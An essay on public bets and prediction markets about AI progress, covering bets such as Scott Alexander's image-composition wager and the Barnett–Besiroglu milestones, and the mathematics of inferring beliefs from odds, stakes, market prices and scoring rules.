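In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image generators would learn to draw a scene as described. The leading generator, DALL-E 2, usually drew everything in a request but mixed up which parts belonged together. When Alexander asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the lipstick tended to end up on the astronaut. Vitor thought that solving this would take something close to human-level intelligence.

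Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025 the best available generator would make ten pictures of each of five scenes. Besides the astronaut, these were a woman in a library with a raven carrying a key, a man looking at a cat wearing a top hat, a child on a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball. Alexander would win if at least three scenes had one picture that was right in every detail. Gwern Branwen would settle any disagreement.

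Three months later, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had managed the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so the pictures showed robots instead. Readers protested, and Edwin Chen of the data-labeling company Surge AI asked his staff to grade the pictures. They accepted only the cat. The llama had something like a globe on its tail, the basketball was more orange than red, and the robot didn't look much like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim. He couldn't have collected in 2022 anyway, because the terms called for a test on a single day in 2025.

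Surge tried again in January 2024, and DALL-E 3 succeeded on two scenes. Forecasters on Metaculus had expected more, and *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) stood at 90% before it resolved as "No". Reasonable graders could also disagree. In December 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* gave Google's newer model, Imagen 3, four scenes out of five, while Alexander counted three.

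On the agreed day, ChatGPT 4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Branwen ruled that Alexander had won, and accepted the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

Alexander's win alone doesn't show whether the generator is reliable or just gets lucky occasionally, and the first attempts are much better evidence of that. Suppose a generator gets each scene right one time in ten. With ten tries per scene, it has a 65% chance of producing at least one good picture of a given scene (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and about a 77% chance of getting three or more of the five scenes. Its chance of drawing all five correctly at the first attempt is 1 in 100,000.

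In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus grants that Alexander won on the specifics but denies that AI has mastered composition. Alexander himself reported that 4o failed on a longer request involving a fox, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven. The bet settled whether a generator could draw at least three of five particular scenes, but the two men still disagree about what that ability shows.

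### The Barnett–Besiroglu bet

In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong put more than a 30% chance on AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They would bet that no more than one of seven milestones would occur by a deadline. This is where each milestone stood on 1 January 2026, applying the written criteria:

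| Milestone | Position on 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU | Unclear: averages were well above 80%, but one weak subject is enough to fail |
| A training run of over 10³⁰ operations, or one costing $1 billion at cloud prices | Unclear: known runs were more than a thousand times smaller than 10³⁰, and the cost depends on disputed estimates |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | Met in 2024 |
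| Over 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, with one attempt each | Unclear: developers had largely moved on to harder tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Met in July 2025 |
| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed | Not met |
| Tesla's self-driving system making fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not met: Tesla had not published the required error rate, which includes mistakes that a human driver prevented |

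Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds with a deadline of 1 January 2026, or 3 to 1 in their favor with a deadline of 1 January 2030. A reader called Tomás B. took the first bet at $500 a side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the second, risking $1,500 against their $500, so he needed at least a 75% chance that two or more milestones would occur to break even on average.

One commenter objected that the longer bet did not contradict the post it answered. A person could believe that dangerous AI was 30% likely and that two of the milestones were 60% likely by 2030. That person would expect to lose $300 by taking Helm-Burger's side (0.6 × $500 − 0.4 × $1,500), so declining the bet would not suggest insincerity. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should think them much likelier than that. He also pointed to the even-odds bet for 2026.

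The reply helps with the shorter bet but not much with the longer one. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but took it because he needed only a 25% chance of winning. Both sides could therefore expect the milestones to happen. The original post's author, who had by then retracted it, thought only the MMLU and APPS milestones were likely in the future the post described, and those two would have been just enough to win.

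#### Two concessions

That summer Google's Minerva model scored over 50% on MATH. Barnett downloaded the problems and found that many required little more than putting numbers into a formula. He lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, exactly break-even on each. By November he expected to lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December, and both men paid.

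Neither owed anything yet. GPT-4 had averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the criteria required more than 80% in each of the test's 57 subjects, and Barnett doubted that GPT-4 had achieved that. He said he had not lost, but that if he won now, it would probably be on a technicality and wouldn't be interesting.

Later results supported him. Google reported 91.1% on MATH in May 2024 for a version of Gemini specialized in mathematics, and the Olympiad gold followed in the summer of 2025. Two milestones were enough to lose both bets, so on the ordinary reading Barnett and Besiroglu would have owed the money by July 2025. One reader later counted every benchmark and mathematics milestone as met, but the written criteria don't clearly support that many.

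A stubborn bettor might still have disputed the MATH result. The terms exclude results from models that saw test problems during training, and one commenter cited a study as evidence that this had happened. Another replied that the study had changed the numbers in the problems, which can make them harder for anyone. If a judge had excluded the MATH scores, only the Olympiad would clearly have counted, and the other side might have won the 2026 bet.

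Conceding early costs money if the loser still has some chance, q, of winning. In the even-odds bet, conceding means losing $500 for certain, while waiting means winning $500 with probability q and losing $500 otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth 1,000q dollars more. In the 2030 bet the difference is 2,000q dollars. At a 5% chance of winning each bet, the two concessions together cost $150 in expectation. In return, Barnett avoided what he had called years of people declaring victory early. By early 2025, according to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, traders gave the pair a 2% chance of winning the 2030 bet.

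One of the winners accepted the money but reserved the option of returning it if the world turned out unexpectedly well. Bettors can write that into the terms:

> Either side may concede early by paying its full stake. If the conceding side turns out to have won, the recipient returns the payment within one month of the deadline.

They should also list who is in the bet. Another reader thought he had joined by replying to the offer, but after Barnett conceded, he learned that Barnett had taken his reply only as an expression of interest.

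#### What Barnett learned

Barnett published a review of his own milestones and was shocked by how carelessly he had chosen most of them. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so 80% is less impressive than it sounds. Spending on training runs would have passed the threshold in about three and a half years if the existing trend had continued. The earlier record on MATH was only 6.9% because nobody had fine-tuned anything larger than GPT-2, a small, old model. The APPS tests accepted some incorrect programs. The dishwashing robot was the only milestone he still thought was a sound choice.

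A reader argued that because Barnett had lost so early, he should now expect AGI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett answered that this depended on what AGI meant. Over two years he had moved his median date for AI that does very well on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI that radically transforms the human condition from about 2070 to 2047. The bet had mostly tested the first kind of progress, and he still expected regulation, war or other setbacks to delay the second.

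### Caplan declines to concede

After ChatGPT earned a D on a midterm in Caplan's labor economics course, Caplan bet Barnett in *AI Bet!* that AI would not be earning As six years later. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses and grade it as he would a student. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five.

Caplan grades the exams that decide his own bet, so Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok, who may replace a flawed or unfairly graded exam with an older one. More than four replacements cancel the bet. Barnett paid his $500 in advance, and Caplan's heirs keep it if death or incapacity prevents either man from carrying out the terms.

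Under the payment clause, Caplan "owes Matthew $500" if Barnett wins, which is the same amount Barnett gets back if the bet is canceled. Taken literally, this means Barnett would gain nothing by winning. The two men presumably mean that Caplan returns the deposit and pays another $500, and the clause needs a sentence to that effect.

In March 2023 GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73 out of 100, where 60 was enough for an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan says he first suspected that the model had seen his published answers, but knowledgeable friends told him it had not. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports a better check, a new exam on which the model scored 74 out of 90, with As starting at 50. Barnett had also graded GPT-4 on the first exam himself. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he gave it the same grade but wasn't yet sure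 that current AI could win him the bet.

Caplan admitted that he had been wrong to rely on the poor record of overhyped technologies. He still refused to concede, giving himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. That figure is reasonable because an AI with a 90% chance of an A on each exam would miss the grade on two or more of the six about 11% of the time.

Waiting also suits him financially. If he pays $1,000 in January 2029 and prices rise by 3% a year, the payment will be worth about $840 in 2023 money. He doesn't appear to have conceded since, and the bet remains formally open. In February 2025, traders on Manifold put his chance of winning at 7%.

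### How far a result should move an observer

In November 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six hard problems for the world's best school students. Christiano put the chance at 8% in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16% to score the bet, in which they staked credibility instead of money.

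In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental models had each solved the same five problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that the forecast had come true. Both forecasters had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. The likelihood ratio is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave, so it was 16/8, or 2, in Yudkowsky's favor. Without a gold medal it would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favor.

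An observer applies the ratio by multiplying the odds they previously gave to one forecaster being the better guide:

| Confidence in Yudkowsky over Christiano beforehand | After a gold medal | If there had been none |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 19% |
| 50% | 67% | 48% |
| 80% | 89% | 79% |

Someone who strongly preferred Christiano's judgment should still prefer it, though less strongly. A commenter who had put the chance at 30% earned more credit than either man, by a factor of almost 2 over Yudkowsky and almost 4 over Christiano.

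Another commenter thought that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too much and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved the doubling to a footnote. He and Yudkowsky had each thought about the question for a few hours at most, so the result tested their quick judgments about a contest more than their theories of AI. A factor of 2 is right for comparing the two published numbers but too large for comparing the two accounts of how AI will develop, because either forecaster could have reached a different number from the same account after a few more hours of work.

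Christiano also said in advance how a gold medal would change his own views. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a sudden takeoff in AI capabilities from 30% to 50%. These changes correspond to likelihood ratios of 2 and 2.3. To be consistent, he also had to become slightly less confident if no AI won gold. If x is his probability of transformative AI in that case, then

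0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × x = 25%,

so x is 23.7%. The drop is small because he already expected no gold medal.

The details of the result may matter more than the medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than anything AI had solved. Christiano had foreseen a role for luck. The forecast covered four annual contests, and in some years four solved problems are enough for gold.

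### Winning on a technicality

Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests. That is usually problem 6, but he specified problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. In 2024 the second condition applied, and a Google system solved problem 6 but failed on problem 3. Without that condition, critics could have said that his 4% event had happened, although the system also took longer than the contest allows.

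The gold medal forecast was worded less precisely. Yudkowsky had said the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano required an AI built before the contest. On the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders argued over whether a newer model's result on the 2024 paper would count. Christiano then said he would concede if there was a credible public report that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had earned gold on that year's problems.

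Some disputes never get resolved. Nintil's *A list of all my bets* includes a $100 bet with Miles Brundage that no program would beat professional players at the video game StarCraft in 2018. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals that year, but it may have won by issuing commands faster than a person could. The bettors had assumed the match would be fair but hadn't written down a speed limit, and the list gives the bet's status as "Unclear".

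Observers can avoid much of this trouble by scoring forecasts against what happened instead of against the judge's verdict. Suppose a robot cleans unfamiliar kitchens, but only in one hotel chain whose kitchens are all nearly alike, and the judge awards Ruth the bet. If Ruth and Paul had both given a 15% chance to a partial success of this kind, the likelihood ratio is 1, so Ruth should collect her $400 but get no extra credit as a forecaster.

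Checking whether a forecast event has happened takes some work. *Hurtling through 2026* describes consulting two AI models about a forecast that AI would create games from a one-paragraph description. The models answered that it had probably come true, citing games on sale that sellers advertised as almost entirely made by AI. The paper says people probably did more of the work on those games than the forecast allowed, though a good AI system might be able to meet the forecast's standard.

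### Which results people hear about

Likelihood ratios multiply across independent bets, so a long record can be strong evidence even if each result is weak evidence. After winning his first 14 settled bets, Caplan argued that a person who wins 14 out of 14 almost certainly has superior knowledge and judgment. He had won all 20 of his settled bets by the time he published a full inventory at Econlib.

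That depends on whom he is superior to. Suppose Caplan gave himself a 90% chance in each bet and his opponents gave him 50%. Twenty wins then favor him over his opponents by 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000 to 1. But the people who bet against him are those most convinced he is wrong. If a typical forecaster would have given him 88%, the same record favors him over that forecaster by only about 1.6 to 1. The exam bet will probably end the streak, and his complete list makes it hard to hide a loss.

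Many disagreements never become bets. Barnett was surprised that only two people took his offer, given how many readers of the forum expected AGI soon. If nobody had taken it, he would have had no loss to report. Reviews such as *2025 in AI predictions* partly correct for this by grading forecasts whether or not anyone bet on them, though the reviewer still has to choose which forecasts to include. That review rates Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false.

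A prepaid bet on extinction can only be publicly settled in the optimist's favor. If people are alive in January 2030, Caplan can announce that he has beaten Yudkowsky, but if humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to report that Yudkowsky won. The published record of such bets will therefore show optimists winning every time, whether the risk was 1% or 90%.

On the usual calculation, survival is still some evidence for the optimist. If the pessimist put extinction at 50% and the optimist put it near zero, survival favors the optimist by a factor of 2. If the pessimist said 10%, the factor is only 1.1. Ten bets at 50% with the same deadline all depend on the same event, so survival would still favor the optimists by a factor of 2, not 2¹⁰. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors should treat their survival as even that much evidence, since they could not have observed any other result.

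## What probability a bet reveals

In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey described proposing a bet and finding the lowest odds a person will accept as the old, established way to measure belief. If Ruth will back the kitchen robot at 4 to 1 but no lower, her probability for it is 20%.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made the idea stricter by having a person name a price for a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens, knowing that an opponent could then choose to buy or sell at that price. Ruth, who puts the robot at 35%, should name 35 cents, because at any other price the opponent could leave her with a bet she expects to lose money on. Her prices for tickets on and against the robot must also add up to $1. If she prices the first at 35 cents and the second at 75 cents, the opponent can sell her both for $1.10. Exactly one will pay $1, so she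 loses 10 cents whatever happens. Only prices that obey the rules of probability prevent a guaranteed loss, so de Finetti treated the prices as probabilities.

Public bets on AI rarely work this way. Each bettor already knows which side they want and stops negotiating once the terms are good enough. Ramsey warned that the method was inexact, partly because an extra dollar means less to a richer person and partly because some people enjoy betting and others dislike it.

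### What an accepted bet rules out

In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who wants to restrict AI companies, offered on the Effective Altruism Forum to bet on a crash in the AI market. He would pay $3,125 if there was no crash within about a year and collect $25,000 if there was one. He described these as odds of 1 to 7, which imply a 12.5% chance of a crash, although the sums he named break even at 11.1% (3,125/28,125). Yet he had guessed elsewhere that the chance of a crash that year was 40%. When a reader asked why he was offering such poor odds, he answered that he wanted to profit.

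Someone who hopes to profit from a bet asks for the best odds that anyone will accept, and those depend on what other people believe. So Ellen's offer need not be a sign that she was optimistic about AI, though another reader took it as one because a general market crash alone seemed likelier than one in seven. Competition would limit the odds she could get, since nobody would give her 8 to 1 if another pessimist were content with 5 to 1, but in a private bet there may be no such rival.

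Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster, negotiated the final terms. Ellen pays $5,000 if there is no crash by the end of 2026, and Abramovitch pays $25,000 if there is. Unusually, they published their beliefs beside the odds:

| | Stake | Published chance of a crash | What the odds imply | Expected gain on own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellen | $5,000 | About 25% | At least 16.7% | $2,500 |
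| Abramovitch | $25,000 | About 4% | At most 16.7% | $3,800 |

The odds alone imply only that Ellen put the probability of a crash at 16.7% or higher and Abramovitch put it at 16.7% or lower. Even that assumes both men cared only about the money and expected to collect it. A refusal could narrow the range. If Ellen had turned down 3 to 1, that would suggest he put the probability below 25%. But people also turn down bets because the gain is too small or they distrust the other side, so a refusal is weaker evidence than an acceptance.

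The terms define a crash as at least two of the following:

1. OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
2. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
3. Nvidia's data center revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter from the third of 2025 to the fourth of 2026.

All three measure revenue, but Ellen thought a crash was most likely to begin with investors and that subscription revenue might mostly hold up. He could therefore be right about the crash and still lose the bet. His 40% was for a loosely defined crash, and he had said he would lower it once a few fixed measures determined whether a crash had happened. The odds therefore limit only his probability that the written criteria would be met.

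Beliefs also change after signing. Ellen later cut his estimate of his chance of winning to about one in eight, which meant an expected loss of $1,250, but he said he would honor the commitment. The open bet was therefore not evidence that he still put the probability of a crash above 16.7%.

By early 2026 Ellen could no longer win. OpenAI had taken in $13.1 billion in 2025, and one reader calculated that both it and Anthropic had already passed their thresholds for 2026 as well. Revenue already earned can't fall back below a threshold, and meeting the Nvidia condition alone would not be enough for Ellen to win. Abramovitch agreed with the calculation, asked Ellen for payment months before the deadline and said he would happily make a similar new bet.

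### What the size of the stake adds

An outsider can learn more by comparing a stake with the bettor's wealth. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what share of their wealth gamblers should risk if they want it to grow as fast as possible over many bets. At odds of b to 1 and a probability p of winning, a gambler who stakes a share f multiplies their wealth by 1 + bf after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of these factors,

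p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f),

which is highest when

f = p − (1 − p)/b.

Someone who gives the robot a 30% chance and is offered 4 to 1 should stake 0.3 − 0.7/4, or 12.5% of their wealth. Here is what the rule recommends at those odds to a person with $200,000:

| Probability of the robot | Share of wealth | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | $0 |
| 25% | 6.25% | $12,500 |
| 30% | 12.5% | $25,000 |
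| 50% | 37.5% | $75,000 |
| 90% | 87.5% | $175,000 |

Solving for p gives (1 + bf)/(1 + b), so in principle an observer can infer the belief from the stake. If this person stakes $100, the answer is 20.04%. But such a token stake is little use for measuring how far the bettor's probability lies above the break-even, because someone who is 90% sure of the robot might also bet $100 for fun.

Serious bettors also usually stake less than the Kelly amount. Abramovitch was risking $25,000 to win $5,000, so b was 0.2. The rule would have him stake 76% of his wealth at 96% confidence, 40% at 90%, and nothing at 83.3%. Kelly assumed that gamblers know their true chances. Bettors who suspect their estimate is a few points off have good reason to stake much less, so a modest stake may reflect either a moderate belief or an extreme one held with some doubt.

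Large stakes also distort the odds. Suppose Ruth has $1,000 in total and Paul will bet only if she stakes $250 at 4 to 1. In expected dollars, she breaks even with a 20% chance of winning. But if she cares equally about equal percentage changes in her wealth, she needs at least a 29% chance before she should accept. An outsider who sees her refuse might conclude that she puts the robot's chance below 20%, when she might put it at 28%.

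### When a dollar is worth less in one outcome

Risk aversion matters less as stakes shrink, but a low collection factor distorts even the smallest bet. The odds a person will accept depend on their probability for each outcome multiplied by the value of money in that outcome, and the two factors can't be separated from the odds alone. Suppose one person gives the robot a 20% chance and values money equally in both outcomes, while another gives it a 50% chance but would get only a quarter as much use from a dollar if the robot arrived. Both break even at 4 to 1, so they would accept and refuse the same small bets on the robot, and offering them more such bets wouldn't tell them apart.

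Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler's 1988 paper *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), compares three ways to get an expert to reveal the probability of an event: lotteries, scoring rules, and promissory notes that pay out if the event occurs. All three work if the expert only wants to maximize expected money. If the expert is risk-averse, promissory notes and scoring rules become accurate as the payments approach zero, but only if the expert has no other stake in the event.

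A lottery removes the effect of risk aversion, even when the payments are large. Ruth chooses between two tickets. One gives her a prize if the robot arrives, and the other gives her the same prize if a wheel with a known chance of red stops on red. Her probability that the robot will arrive is the chance of red at which she doesn't mind which ticket she gets. Her risk aversion doesn't affect the choice because both tickets have the same two possible outcomes, the prize or nothing.

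But suppose she thinks the robot has a 50% chance of arriving, and the prize would be a quarter as useful to her if the robot arrived. The robot ticket is then worth 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.125 of a full prize. The wheel pays on red whether or not the robot arrives, so with a chance x of red it is worth x × (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1), or 0.625x. She is indifferent between the two when x is 20%, the same wrong answer that the odds gave. If the event were human extinction, she would prefer the wheel at any chance above zero, and the procedure would put her probability at zero even if she thought extinction was likely.

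Kadane and Winkler obtained especially extreme results for a market in equilibrium, and the Kelly rule shows how these can arise. Suppose Ruth has $1,000, gives the robot a 30% chance, and can buy shares in it at 20 cents. She stakes $125, which leaves her with $1,500 if the robot arrives and $875 if it doesn't. An extra dollar would now do less for her in the world with the robot, because she would be richer there. The lowest odds she should accept on a further small bet satisfy

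0.3 × b/1,500 = 0.7/875,

so b is 4. An observer who measured her belief this way would get 20%, which is just the market price. Any trader who follows the rule will give that answer after trading, whether they believe 10% or 60%.

An observer needs more than bets on the event to separate belief from value. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) adds hypothetical choices to the real ones. In a simplified version, Ruth imagines that the robot's chance is known to be 50% and says how she would trade money in one world for money in the other. If she would want $4 in the world with the robot for every $1 she gave up in the world without it, her collection factor is 0.25. Her actual break-even odds of 4 to 1 then correspond to a belief of 50%.

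She has no money at stake in the hypothetical answer, so she may give it carelessly. Karni and Mongin (2000) also point out, in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, that the 1983 method relies on an arbitrary choice of the hypothetical probability and doesn't guarantee a unique result. An alternative set of axioms does guarantee one, but its probabilities may differ from the standard theory's, even for people whose choices look as if money were equally useful to them in every outcome. In *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent*, Karni (1999) designed an experiment to recover the beliefs of people who value money differently in different outcomes but otherwise follow expected utility theory.

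People who make public bets on AI don't take part in such experiments, but they could state their collection factor beside the odds, as Ellen and Abramovitch stated their probabilities. Readers would then at least know which calculation the bettor had in mind.

### Publicity and hedging

How far a wish for publicity distorts the odds depends on the size of the stake. Suppose Ruth stakes S dollars and values the publicity at s dollars whoever wins. Her break-even probability becomes

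p = (1 − s/S)/(1 + b).

A bettor who stakes $100 at 4 to 1 breaks even if the probability of winning is 20%. Publicity worth $50 to her lowers that break-even probability to 10%, and publicity worth $100 lowers it to zero. With a $10,000 stake, $100 of publicity lowers it only to 19.8%. Larger stakes therefore protect better against this motive, although they also attract more attention.

A bet can be worth taking at a lower probability if the winnings would arrive when money is more useful. Ellen called his bet a hedge because he meant to give the winnings to organizers who could act against AI companies weakened by a crash. If he thought money would do twice as much good after a crash, his break-even probability would fall from 16.7% to 9.1%. His later estimate of one in eight, or 12.5%, would then still have justified the bet.

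### Market prices on AGI

A prediction market combines many such bets into one price, and newspapers often report the price as a probability. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* is a cryptocurrency wallet's page for a contract that seems to come from Kalshi. On 3 April 2026 it gave these prices:

| OpenAI announces AGI | Price | Increase over the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15% | |
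| Before 2028 | 26% | 11 points, for 2027 |
| Before 2030 | 44% | 18 points, for 2028 and 2029 |

If these figures are read as probabilities, the chance of an announcement is about 13% in each year from 2027 to 2029, provided none has come earlier. In late 2025, The Information reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied a chance of 11% to 15% for 2026. The April price was still at the top of that range, although a quarter of the year had passed without an announcement.

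The contract pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI also verifies the outcome. This avoids an argument over what AGI means, but it makes the contract a bet on what OpenAI will say. OpenAI might make the claim early to impress investors, or hold it back for commercial or legal reasons. Another company might also reach AGI first. According to The Information, Google DeepMind was the favorite in two markets on Manifold, and Manifold's traders thought AGI was as likely to arrive after 2036 as before.

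That forecast can be consistent with a 44% chance of an announcement before 2030. Suppose a trader puts AGI by then at 20% and expects OpenAI to announce it in half of those cases. That gives 10 points. The other 34 could come from a 42.5% chance that OpenAI makes a premature or disputed claim if AGI has not arrived (0.8 × 42.5% = 34%). The price doesn't show whether a trader reached 44% this way or by assigning all 44 points to real AGI and none to false claims.

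Locking up money until a bet settles also makes the price a less precise guide to traders' probabilities. Suppose savings earn 4% and the exchange pays no interest. Under Page and Clemen's rule, a trader who holds to the end of 2029 should buy at 44 cents only if they put the probability of an announcement above 51%, and bet against it only if they put the probability below 35%. The 51% limit is a little too high, because an announcement would let the buyer collect sooner. Interest on positions, which Kalshi pays, narrows the gap between the limits.

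Page and Clemen also compared a large set of past trades with the outcomes. Prices were fairly accurate shortly before settlement, but further ahead the markets overpriced unlikely events and underpriced likely ones. A low price on a distant milestone is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, at least where the exchange pays no interest.

Traders have put plenty of money into AI questions that settle soon. The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026) reports that by 28 October a Polymarket contract on when Anthropic would list its shares had drawn $6 million in trading, and another on its closing market value about $3 million. Traders on Kalshi could bet on which bank would lead the offering. With a listing expected the following month, tying up money in these bets cost traders almost nothing. The prices may forecast the listing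 well, but they reveal very little about when AI will change the world.

### Traders who already know

Questions about one company's plans also attract people who know the answer. The Information described AI companies rushing to stop employees from using confidential information to bet on prediction markets. Bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in one week.

Insiders can make a price more accurate. If OpenAI's staff know that an announcement is coming and buy shares, the price rises before the public hears about it. But the risk of trading against insiders can drive other people away. Suppose Paul thinks an announcement this year is 10% likely and would like to sell a share at 15 cents. Someone offers to buy it, and Paul thinks this offer would be twice as likely if the announcement were already planned. The offer should raise his estimate to about 18%, so he no longer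 wants to sell at 15 cents. If enough outsiders reason like this, few trades take place and the price may stop reflecting what any of them believe.

Insiders may also be able to affect the outcome of the AGI contract. An employee with some influence over the wording or date of an announcement could profit from using that influence. A sudden rise in the price would then be evidence about a press release, and only indirectly about the technology.

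### A price on extinction

A share that pays if humanity dies out can never pay its holder, so consider the opposite share, which pays $1 if people are still alive in three years. A trader can buy it or leave the money in savings at 4%. Both would be useless after an extinction, so the trader only has to compare what they return if people survive. In that case, a dollar in savings grows to about $1.12, so the share is the better choice at any price below 89 cents, whether the trader puts the chance of extinction at zero or at 50%.

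Competition among savers should therefore push the price to about 89 cents, and the exchange would show an 11% chance of extinction whatever the savers believed. If the exchange began paying 4% interest on positions, the displayed chance would fall toward zero without anyone thinking extinction less likely. A trader who would otherwise spend the money soon might value the share differently, but would leave it to the savers. This is another form of Hanson's objection to the Apocalypse Bet, because the price again reflects an interest rate.

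Play money removes some of these costs. The creator of a Manifold market about Yudkowsky's forecasts of doom, with a date of 2030, argued that the chance of the world ending before then distorts the price less than people might think. Most traders don't expect that, so they bet as usual. Manifold was also giving traders automatic interest-free loans on their bets, so a trader who expected the world to end could bet freely on later events without expecting to repay the loans.

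The loans offset the cost of tying up play money, but they don't reward anyone for being right about extinction. A trader who bets on extinction loses play money if the world survives and gains nothing if it doesn't, while a trader who bets on survival can only win. Everyone who wants a higher score should therefore push the price toward zero. Any price above that must come from people who trade for fun, to express an opinion, or to sell at a profit later. The price may still work as a rough poll of Manifold's users.

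### Scoring forecasts on nearer questions

A scoring rule pays forecasters according to how close their stated probabilities come to what happens. The most common is the Brier score, which takes the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If Ruth believes 35% and reports q, her expected score is

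0.35 × (1 − q)² + 0.65 × q².

Her expected score is 0.2275 if she reports 35%, 0.25 if she reports 20%, and 0.29 if she reports 60%. Lower scores are better, so she does best by reporting her true belief of 35%. A rule with this property is called "proper". It gives her actual probability, while an accepted bet gives only a limit on it, and she doesn't have to find an opponent.

Scoring rules have some of the same weaknesses as bets. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* cites a 1970 result by Winkler and Murphy on the quadratic rule, the type that includes the Brier score: risk-averse forecasters shift their reports toward equal probabilities for all outcomes, while risk-seeking ones make theirs too extreme. If the question is about extinction, a forecaster who collects a reward only if the world survives does best by reporting a probability of zero.

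The remedy is to score people on events that settle within a year or two, then give more weight to the best forecasters' predictions about later events. Identifying the best forecasters takes many questions. Suppose each of a series of independent events has a 35% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 35% each time while another says 20%. The first has a better expected score by 0.0225 per question, but luck makes the difference on any single question vary by much more, so it takes about 160 questions for the expected lead to reach twice its standard error. Even then, the first forecaster has shown skill only at questions with short deadlines, and may not be as good at forecasting a technology that has never existed.

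### Predicting another panel's answer

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose rewarding forecasters for how well they predict other people's forecasts, which an organizer can check immediately. The organizer divides people with strong records into independent groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The closest predictions earn the most, and forecasters can be paid without having to wait, or survive, until 2100.

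Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the incentive in terms of a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. If Ruth expects the other group to try to be accurate, her best way to predict its answer is to look for the correct answer herself.

But people can also agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. If all three say zero, or all three say 100 million, none can gain by changing their answer alone. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if Bob and Charlie know that Anna will do the work regardless, and everyone expects people who do the work to reach the same conclusion.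 This last assumption is doubtful for AI, where well-informed people have studied the question for years and still disagree enormously.

#### What the experiments found

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions with answers. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people recruited online, not counting those they excluded for failed checks or rushed answers, to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. They promised one group $100 prizes for the forecasts closest to the truth. A second group competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of superforecasters, people who had excelled in earlier tournaments. A control group had prizes drawn at random. The table gives each group's median error on a standardized scale, where a more negative number means greater accuracy:

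| Group | Median error |
|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 |
| Scored against the panel | −0.52 |
| Scored against the truth | −0.53 |
| The superforecasters themselves | −0.87 |

The two scored groups were statistically indistinguishable on this measure, and both beat the control group. They spent similar amounts of time on the survey. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of possible values, the people scored against the panel did slightly worse than those scored against the truth (−0.51 versus −0.61).

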